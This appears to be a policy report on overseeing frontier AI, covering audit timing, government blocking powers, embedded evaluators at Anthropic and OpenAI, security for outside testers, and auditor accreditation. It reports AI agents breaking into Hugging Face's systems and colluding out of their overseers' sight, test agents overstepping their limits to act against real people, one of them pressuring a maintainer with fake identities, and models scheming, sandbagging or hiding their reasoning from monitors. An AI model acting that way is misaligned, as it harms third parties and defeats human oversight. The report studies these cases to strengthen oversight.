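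Staging can also delay the audit. If the auditors find a serious problem in the short check and have to repeat the full audit, they finish on day 155, a week later than if they had waited for the final model. If the chance of this is *p*, the average finishing day is 127 + 28*p*, which is earlier than day 148 as long as *p* is below 0.75. But this holds only if the auditors can order the repeat, and a developer with a launch date four days away will press them to accept the short check.

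### Which changes should force a full repeat

The proposals only partly settle when a changed model must be retested. *Certified Safe* would require a large, representative share of the tests to be repeated after any fine-tuning between testing and approval, but not after a change in who may use the model or for what. The rule is looser after release. A developer that fine-tunes a model to fix a newly discovered weakness would have to notify the regulator, but the model would stay in use while a sample of the tests is repeated. This is sensible for urgent repairs, but it gives developers a reason to get a model approved first and improve it afterwards.

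The tolerance ranges could serve as a better trigger. Suppose that, in the earlier example of forty programs with known security flaws, the day-90 checkpoint breaks into 12, and the developer predicts that the finished model will break into between 14 and 20. If the finished model breaks into 17, the audit probably still describes it well. If it breaks into 26, something happened in the last month that the developer did not foresee. The developer's other predictions then deserve less trust, including those for abilities that the short check did not cover, so the auditors should start again.

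Some changes would justify repeating the review regardless of the scores. These include a new training method, because the old predictions did not cover it, and a new kind of ability. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model found during training to be able to use the internet on its own, which would lead the regulator to add a requirement and a new experiment. If only the filters around a model change, the auditors would need to attack the safeguards again but not retest the model without them, because its underlying abilities stay the same.

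How close a model is to a dangerous threshold also matters, so a minor update to a model near one may deserve more testing than a major update to a weak model. The forum post *Staged release*, on opening models to users gradually, argues that small improvements need little caution until models reach the point where one could enable catastrophic misuse. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold suggests that frontier models are now at or near that point.

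The question has become more pressing since 2024. *Certified Safe* assumed a new generation of models every one to two years, and Belfield assumed that a company would do one or two frontier training runs a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026. If each had needed a full 28-day audit, the auditors would have spent 112 days on one company. If only GPT-5.5 had needed one, the auditors would have given GPT-6 Astra only short checks.

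### Delay and competition

Amodei would like AI regulation to resemble the FAA's. But in the same essay he complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the US and European approval systems, and he asks for reforms to speed this up. Sexton worries that a government tester would be similarly slow, citing the US drug regulator, which in 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a process ended.

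*Certified Safe* tries to avoid this by doing most of the planning during training and having the developer submit each result as soon as it is ready. The worked timetable suggests that the wait could be fairly short, and part of it would replace testing time that companies already allow. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it. But checks during training also place demands on the developer's staff. Gomez (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, observes that frequent audits stay up to date but create friction for the development and safety teams. The safety staff who answer an auditor's questions would often otherwise be running the company's tests.

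A law could also set a deadline for the review. In 1938, Congress gave the US drug regulator 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and in 1962 it raised this to 180 days, after thalidomide caused birth defects. A deadline protects companies from a slow regulator. But if a company may proceed when time runs out, an understaffed regulator will let models through without examining them properly, which seems like a real danger at CAISI's present budget.

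A US developer that had to wait for review would also lose time to Chinese competitors that did not. *Certified Safe* accepts that regulation must not cause the United States to lose its lead. It argues that the approval process would help protect that lead by requiring better security, because a rival who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. This is a decent argument for security rules, but a weaker one for a long wait before release, when the developer has already secured the model.

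Large companies can bear these requirements more easily than small ones. Belfield thinks the problem is minor because frontier training will soon cost billions of dollars, and compliance would be a small part of the costs of the five to ten companies likely to be able to do it. That is convincing as long as the threshold is high. But if regulators lower it, or base it on capability to catch efficient models, the rules will also cover smaller developers, for whom a month's delay and a team of compliance staff are much more serious. *Certified Safe* mentions subsidies as a remedy. Anthropic, which is asking for mandatory tests, could also afford them better than a new competitor could. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at where the threshold is and who pays for the audits.

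### Political use of a power to block

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, the order followed a jailbreak report from another company rather than any systematic test, and the officials who received the report had taken no part in earlier evaluations. GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable, faced no such order. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War at the time. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

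This is a good example of what critics fear from a power to block models. Sexton uses it to argue for a law, saying that the government can already stop a model and now does so without a procedure, a standard or a duty to give reasons. He wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited, as reversible as possible, and open enough for the public to follow the reasoning. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

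Sexton is right that refusing to pass a law would not take away the government's power to block a model. But an official who has to improvise with export controls probably does so rarely, while one with a permanent blocking power could use it every few months, so the protections against misuse have to be strong. One of the better ones would be a rule letting the government block a model only after an independent tester has reported a specific danger. An administration that wanted to punish a company by blocking its model would then need someone else to report a danger.

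Such a rule would not prevent the opposite abuse, in which the government lets a favoured company release a model that failed its tests. To prevent that, the tester would need the right to publish at least its conclusion, or the law would have to make a pass a condition of approval. Private auditors do not solve this by themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, they report to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who is not required to act.

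### Models at work before release

Outside review before release comes too late for some dangers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's August incident supports this, since the model involved was unreleased and no rule about releases would have applied to it.

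Amodei describes a government power to block deployment, but two of the risks he lists could arise before a model is released. Automated AI research would happen mainly inside the developer, which has the most compute and the best reasons to use an unreleased model for it. A model that escapes human control might also do so there first. If deployment means release to customers, the power would not stop a developer from using a model for three months beforehand to write its successor's code. His proposal also includes security standards and prompt reports of safety incidents, which would apply earlier, but neither requires a company to wait.

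*Certified Safe* goes further by treating use by a company's own employees as a form of deployment that needs approval, with different requirements from a public launch. It also names covert internal use as one of the main ways a company could cheat, and recommends better protection for whistleblowers, since employees may be the only people who know. However, the power it proposes to pause training would not by itself stop staff from using the latest checkpoint. An order to pause would also need to limit what the company may do with that checkpoint, for example by requiring the company to keep it on isolated machines.

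Requiring approval before training avoids this problem, but the board then has to judge a model that nobody can test yet. An additional gate may be most practical when a company first wants to connect a new checkpoint to real systems or let it work on its own for long periods. By then the model can be tested, and most of the harm is still avoidable. The test would have to be quick, perhaps closer to the 7-day check than to the full audit, because developers produce many checkpoints and will want to use the good ones immediately.

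UK AISI does not ask for any such power. It writes that it is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. This is understandable, since it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models. In November, however, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. These include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, insufficient controls on training and on internal use before release, and no legal right for UK AISI to see a model. The committee also pointed out that nothing guarantees action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

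Even with all these powers, a British regulator would have limited control, because most companies that build the most advanced models are in the United States and China. The UK could keep a model off its own market, but it could not order a pause in a training run in Texas or Beijing.

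## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, though no law required it. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. They can examine things that remote testers never see, such as how the company uses unreleased models in its own work and whether anyone would notice if one misbehaved.

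### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research centre GovAI, reports that the first such assessment took place in March 2026 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

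Rein found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined Anthropic's main claims about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, including one in less than a day. But Charnock and colleagues found no mention of a formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a weakness.

Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, but only some METR staff saw it, in redacted form. The public got a short summary in March and more detail in May, as part of a wider METR report on risks at four companies. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the May report, but the public version leaves out some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

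### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

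The evaluators planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

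The evaluators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not take it directly from the company's infrastructure. There was far too much data to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

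OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, and OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the evaluators to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. The evaluators stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

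OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the evaluators' report, and later extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. It's hard to know how much the evaluators influenced that change, since OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they start.

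| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend | All three at least, and later also areas such as the protection of model weights |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and a specific reason for any refusal |
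| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously, with reviews of flexible length as a stopgap |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes; until then, scheduled reviews plus follow-ups after such events |
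| What are the terms? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions and a published response from the developer |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later, the government as a last resort |

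The case for continuous assessment is that companies constantly change their models, monitoring and permissions, so a finding can be out of date within weeks. A fixed period is easier to plan, but nobody knows in advance how long the work will take, and work planned for two days at OpenAI took six. If the developer chooses when to invite evaluators, it may invite them when it expects favourable findings. Unannounced visits would avoid this and are standard in nuclear safeguards, but they are difficult to arrange when evaluators need vetting, company laptops and supervised access.

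Evaluators learn different things from systems, staff and documents. They can test a monitoring system, compare the results with the company's records, and then ask the staff who run the system where they see gaps. Staff may raise concerns they haven't taken to management, but they may also censor themselves or move sensitive conversations somewhere the evaluators can't see.

The recommendations would give evaluators much more freedom to publish than OpenAI allowed in August. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would then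 learn least about the worst results.

The advice on escalation is less complete. A senior safety employee may have reasons to play down a bad finding, so the authors want serious or unresolved concerns to reach a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They don't specify which findings are serious enough, which is probably what a company and its evaluators would argue about most. They also think agreeing on reporting to governments would be difficult while the assessments are voluntary.

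### Following a model through training

An evaluator inside the company can keep testing a model as it changes. In the earlier example of forty programs, a remote tester would see only that successful attacks rose from 12 to 26. An embedded evaluator might see 12, then 13, then 14, then 25. The evaluator could look up what the developer added to training just before the jump from 14 to 25 and ask the staff responsible about it.

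Some problems may be visible only partway through training. A model can become more prone to scheming, which means appearing to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. This tendency can then become hard to detect because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Charnock and colleagues also cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who tested only the last checkpoint could not tell that training had caused the increase.

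Embedded evaluators could also inspect a sample of the training tasks to see whether any reward cheating. Most of this work can run alongside training without delaying a release. Evaluators present throughout training would still need to check the final model, but unlike the auditors in the hypothetical timetable, they would already know about most of the late changes.

Evaluators who are continuously present at a company can also examine models it never plans to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is clearly right, since OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved. But embedded evaluators might also have missed it, because OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access as any evaluator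 would, and the company's monitoring still failed to detect the attack.

### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

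Evaluators quickly responded with terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
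- **Several viewpoints.** The company brings in more than one organisation and lets them explain where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access in public and speak to the company's board directly. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
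- **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they can be confident that their funding will continue.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what highly privileged employees see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The investigation at OpenAI in the summer would have failed the third condition, because OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

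### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day of the Forum's letter. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

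OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and will look at training, evaluations and internal use. Of the announced projects, this seems to come closest to following models through training. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

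Critics doubt that the pilot is what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced to. He thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge but plausibly met OpenAI's weaker commitments under the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises that six companies signed in September. The available terms support him, since Apollo describes its access as "scoped" and both its project and Transluce's have end dates, whereas Amodei promised ongoing access.

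On paper, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. But Anthropic has acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so "employee-like" could mean different things at the two companies.

### Evaluators and their hosts

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months, and hope to be invited back, may go easy on the company. The best evidence for this concern comes from METR, which acknowledged in its report on the Hugging Face incident that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what an evaluator without these concerns would have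 written.

In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that doubts about independence extend to the whole field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders and staff and have close ties to the industry. For example, one signatory of the Forum's letter runs a standards organisation and used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Although such links do not show that anyone softened a finding, they mean that hiring four evaluators may not bring four independent opinions, which weakens the Forum's second condition.

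Accenture is outside this circle, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company or a competitor. They oppose excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the necessary skills. Rotation would weaken the main advantage of a continuous presence, which is that evaluators get to know the company's systems. Having the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings would keep that advantage and is probably the better first step.

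### Trade secrets and cost

Embedded evaluators will learn things unrelated to their assessment by overhearing conversations or seeing how engineers solve problems. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting access to what the assessment needs and checking what evaluators take off site. Working on site can be safer than remote testing with similarly deep access, because remote testing may expose login details over the internet. An evaluator bound by a strict waiting period before joining a competitor may also be less of a risk than an employee who can move to one immediately. Secrecy is therefore a reason for careful rules, but a fairly weak reason to refuse evaluators altogether. But the rules can go too far, because a company that controls its evaluators' notes can also influence what they are able to prove later.

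Companies also worry about legal exposure. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise demand an evaluator's records. While assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators takes on a risk that more secretive competitors avoid.

The work can be expensive. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no other payment. An ordinary assessment should need much less, because this one involved an enormous amount of data. OpenAI has said that the incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing even one like it could save enough money to fund a lot of evaluation.

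The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve than the shortage of money. METR staff now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and they can't spend those hours testing other models before release. Accenture's investment could help if it funds training for new evaluators, but it would help less if it funds hiring evaluators away from existing groups.

### Access that a company can take back

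Embedded evaluators work under agreements with the companies they assess, and the chief executives' promises are voluntary. A company could narrow the scope, withhold a dataset or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may be of little value if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

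Clear terms help to some extent. If a company has to give a reason for each refusal and the evaluator can publish it, outsiders will at least know what the evaluator did not see. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which makes it harder for the company to restrict access quietly. But OpenAI could still get rid of a critical evaluator without breaking any agreement, by letting Transluce's six weeks or Apollo's four months run out and not renewing them.

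## Keeping unreleased models safe in outside hands

Evaluators who work in a developer's office can rely on the developer's machines and security, but remote testers need their own. Each new tester also means more login details, more stored transcripts and more people who know about an unreleased model. In May 2026, a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set out the dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

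Losing the weights would be worst, because a thief could run the model without safeguards and nobody could take back the stolen copy. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Leaked training plans can also be valuable, since a competitor can use them to build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another. Log-probabilities, which grey-box testers can see, can help someone work out a model's size and architecture.

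A tester can tamper with a model only if they can change it. Fine-tuning a separate copy can damage only that copy, so the main danger is that changes might reach the version the developer plans to release.

Test questions need protection too, because later models may score well from memory if the questions end up in their training data. A model may also learn who is testing it and behave differently as a result. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

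Finally, the test itself can do harm, especially a cyber test that gives hacking tools to a model without safeguards. The records can also be dangerous, because a transcript of a biology test on a helpful-only model may contain advice an attacker would want.

### Deeper access and more testers

The risk of stolen weights, tampering and leaked plans depends mostly on how deep the access is. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and ten institutes only send queries, none of them has a copy that could be stolen. Queries still carry some risk, because someone can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models using ordinary customer access.

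The risk of stolen passwords, forgotten accounts, exposed test questions and accidents during tests depends more on the number of institutions. If each institution independently has a 2% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse among ten institutions is about 18%. If all ten hold the same test questions, a leak at any of them spoils the test for everyone. Sharing one platform could reduce the number of weak points, but a single mistake could then affect all ten.

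### The accident at UK AISI

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It ran seven models 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

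Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to other tests, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used those messages.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so none of them broke out of the sandbox by going online. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits, but agents exceeded their limits in some runs with adequate instructions too. The institute used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

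The activity began on Saturday 25 July. Nobody was watching the test itself, and UK AISI's general security monitoring first flagged unusual traffic on Tuesday morning. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert.

Irregular, the private cyber tester, had a similar accident with a different cause. It told models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to OpenAI, the fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. The same test environment produced incidents with other companies' models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the unintended access led some models to take offensive action in the real world.

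Neither accident involved stolen weights. The RUSI taskforce found few documented cases of evaluators' access leading to theft, and it calls some of the risks on its list hypothetical. This is only weak evidence that theft is unlikely, since companies disclose few incidents and a competent thief would try to avoid detection.

### What UK AISI changed, and what it had left to do

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluation activity, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test, and introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It also reassessed how it designs tests, with extra checks that agents can solve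 each task in the intended way.

This was only the first phase of the work, and some evaluations had not resumed. In August, UK AISI had also said it was searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and intended to have METR carry out an independent review. By 26 October, AISI had published an analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did, but its blog had no separate report on the search or the review. The search matters because without it nobody can be confident that July was the first time.

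The accidents also reduced outside testing. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models for several weeks and announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, during UK AISI's pause.

Testers can study some of this behaviour in simulations rather than on real systems. On 28 September, AISI reported on simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. In these simulations, Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. But simulations may be less realistic, which is why UK AISI allowed internet access in July.

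### The RUSI framework

The taskforce drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories: theft of the model, its reconstruction from leaked knowledge, manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these.

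They then rate how much each kind of access would contribute to each danger. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. The table combines their high ratings with the main safeguards they recommend against those dangers.

| What the evaluator can reach | Dangers with a high rating | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to queries | Jailbreaks | Time limits on testing; agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
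| Weights and internal activity, read-only | Theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves (protected computing environments); a ban on exporting data; staff screening |
| Weights and safety controls, with power to change them | Manipulation; jailbreaks; weaponisation; access left open | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting of evaluators; credentials that expire automatically |
| Training data | Reconstruction; accidental exposure | Separate compartments for data; approval only for those who need it |
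| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Tools and outside connections | Access left open | Automatic expiry; regular checks for unused accounts |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access left open | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; automatic expiry |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but they recommend no separate set of safeguards against such manipulation. The third row therefore uses their advice on jailbreaks and other dangers. They rate queries among the least risky kinds of access overall but still recommend protections, because an attacker can use limited access to prepare a more serious attack.

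The developer is responsible for every technical safeguard, such as building the enclaves and closing accounts on time. The developer and evaluators share almost all the procedural and contractual duties, including training staff, storing transcripts securely, destroying data afterwards and reporting breaches. Evaluators would also have to tell the developer about a newly discovered dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. In return, the contract could protect good-faith research from legal liability.

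Although Google funded the project, the framework if anything gives evaluators too little responsibility, since it assigns no duty to them alone. At UK AISI and Irregular, the weak point was the evaluator's own test environment. A developer can ask questions about that environment, but only the evaluator can make sure it is set up correctly before each run. When both sides share that duty, each may assume the other has checked.

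The framework also offers little guidance on accidents of this kind, because it focuses on human attackers and human error and mostly leaves out models that misbehave. It doesn't cover government regulators either. A rule for public institutes would therefore need to add to it.

### What accreditation should require

One of the framework's most useful proposals is to require a security check of each evaluator before it receives access. The body that accredits evaluators should probably run the check, and developers should accept the result. If each developer ran its own, it could use security as an excuse to keep out an evaluator that is critical of it, and a small institute would have to pass a separate check for every developer.

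The requirements should become stricter with deeper access, but that isn't enough. UK AISI's accident involved no access to weights. An institute with only black-box access can still give an agent tools and an internet connection, and the agent can then do damage from the institute's machines. An accreditor therefore needs to assess the harm the model could do to third parties as well as what the evaluator could take from the developer.

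Basic requirements for outside evaluators would include screened staff, hardware keys, accounts that expire, and secure storage for transcripts and test questions. Evaluators that can read or change a model's weights should also have to work in an environment that prevents them from copying the weights.

For the second, a good starting point is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 for organisations that test agents with tools or reduced safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its permissions, giving it credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. UK AISI should have told its agents what was off limits, but Irregular's case shows why that would not be enough, since an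 agent cannot respect a boundary if it has the wrong information about where it is.

An accreditor could turn this into specific rules for high-risk cyber tests. The evaluator would block outside connections unless a named person had approved them. Before each run, staff would try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, which might well have caught Irregular's mistake. They would also check that no fictional target shares a name with a real one. Software would monitor the run and stop it if the agent left the permitted area.

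The rule also needs a deadline for reporting accidents. UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The institute needed time to work out what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Other institutes running similar tests would want that warning within a day or two.

Revoking an evaluator's accreditation automatically after an accident would be a mistake. UK AISI took some risk by publishing an embarrassing report, because it depends on developers' goodwill. If an evaluator lost its accreditation after reporting an accident, other evaluators would have a strong reason to hide theirs. The accreditor could instead suspend the affected type of test until the evaluator had fixed the problem, and withdraw accreditation for concealment or repeated carelessness.

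Developers would need duties too. They know most about how their models behave on very hard tasks, and they should share this before an outsider switches the filters off. After the summer's accidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on each test's scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions.

### Whether small institutes could afford it

Hurel and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their safeguards, but almost any institute could afford security keys, expiring accounts and a checklist for closing projects. Enclaves cost much more, but the framework makes the developer responsible for them.

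Staff are probably the biggest expense. A week has 168 hours, so it takes about five people to keep one person on watch around the clock. Software can do most of the monitoring, but someone has to respond when it raises an alarm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that UK AISI pays less than the private sector. UK AISI had its own security team and help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the first phase of its repairs still took about two months. An institute with a handful of engineers might have to stop testing for much longer after a similar accident.

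Free software helps, and UK AISI has released a toolkit for building sandboxes and parts of its evaluation software. But it had these tools in July. Both accidents came from how people had set up a test, and a small institute would still need someone experienced enough to notice a bad setup.

One inexpensive precaution is to run high-risk tests only while staff are at work. This slows long tests, which is a drawback when evaluators have a model for just a few days. A small institute could also seek accreditation only for tests that need no tools or internet access, such as checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests in the national language. It would then need only the basic protections.

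For dangerous cyber tests, small institutes could save money by sending their tasks and a few staff to a larger institute's facility. Running the tests on a developer's systems would also save money, but the developer would control the environment and might see the questions. Shared public facilities seem better, as long as there are at least two or three, so that an accident at one would not stop all high-risk testing.

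## A proposed system for accrediting AI auditors

Security checks like these need an accreditor to run them, and none seems to be operating yet for frontier AI. The most detailed plan for one is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, set up the non-profit AVERI, which launched alongside the paper, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an action-oriented think tank that hopes to run some pilot audits. It does not plan to do most of the auditing itself.

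Under the plan, auditors would examine a whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct but misleading. A company may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one that the auditor never sees, or it may loosen a filter a week after the audit. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how many such errors the auditor can rule out.

### The four assurance levels

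| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through queries, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
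| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's internal test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
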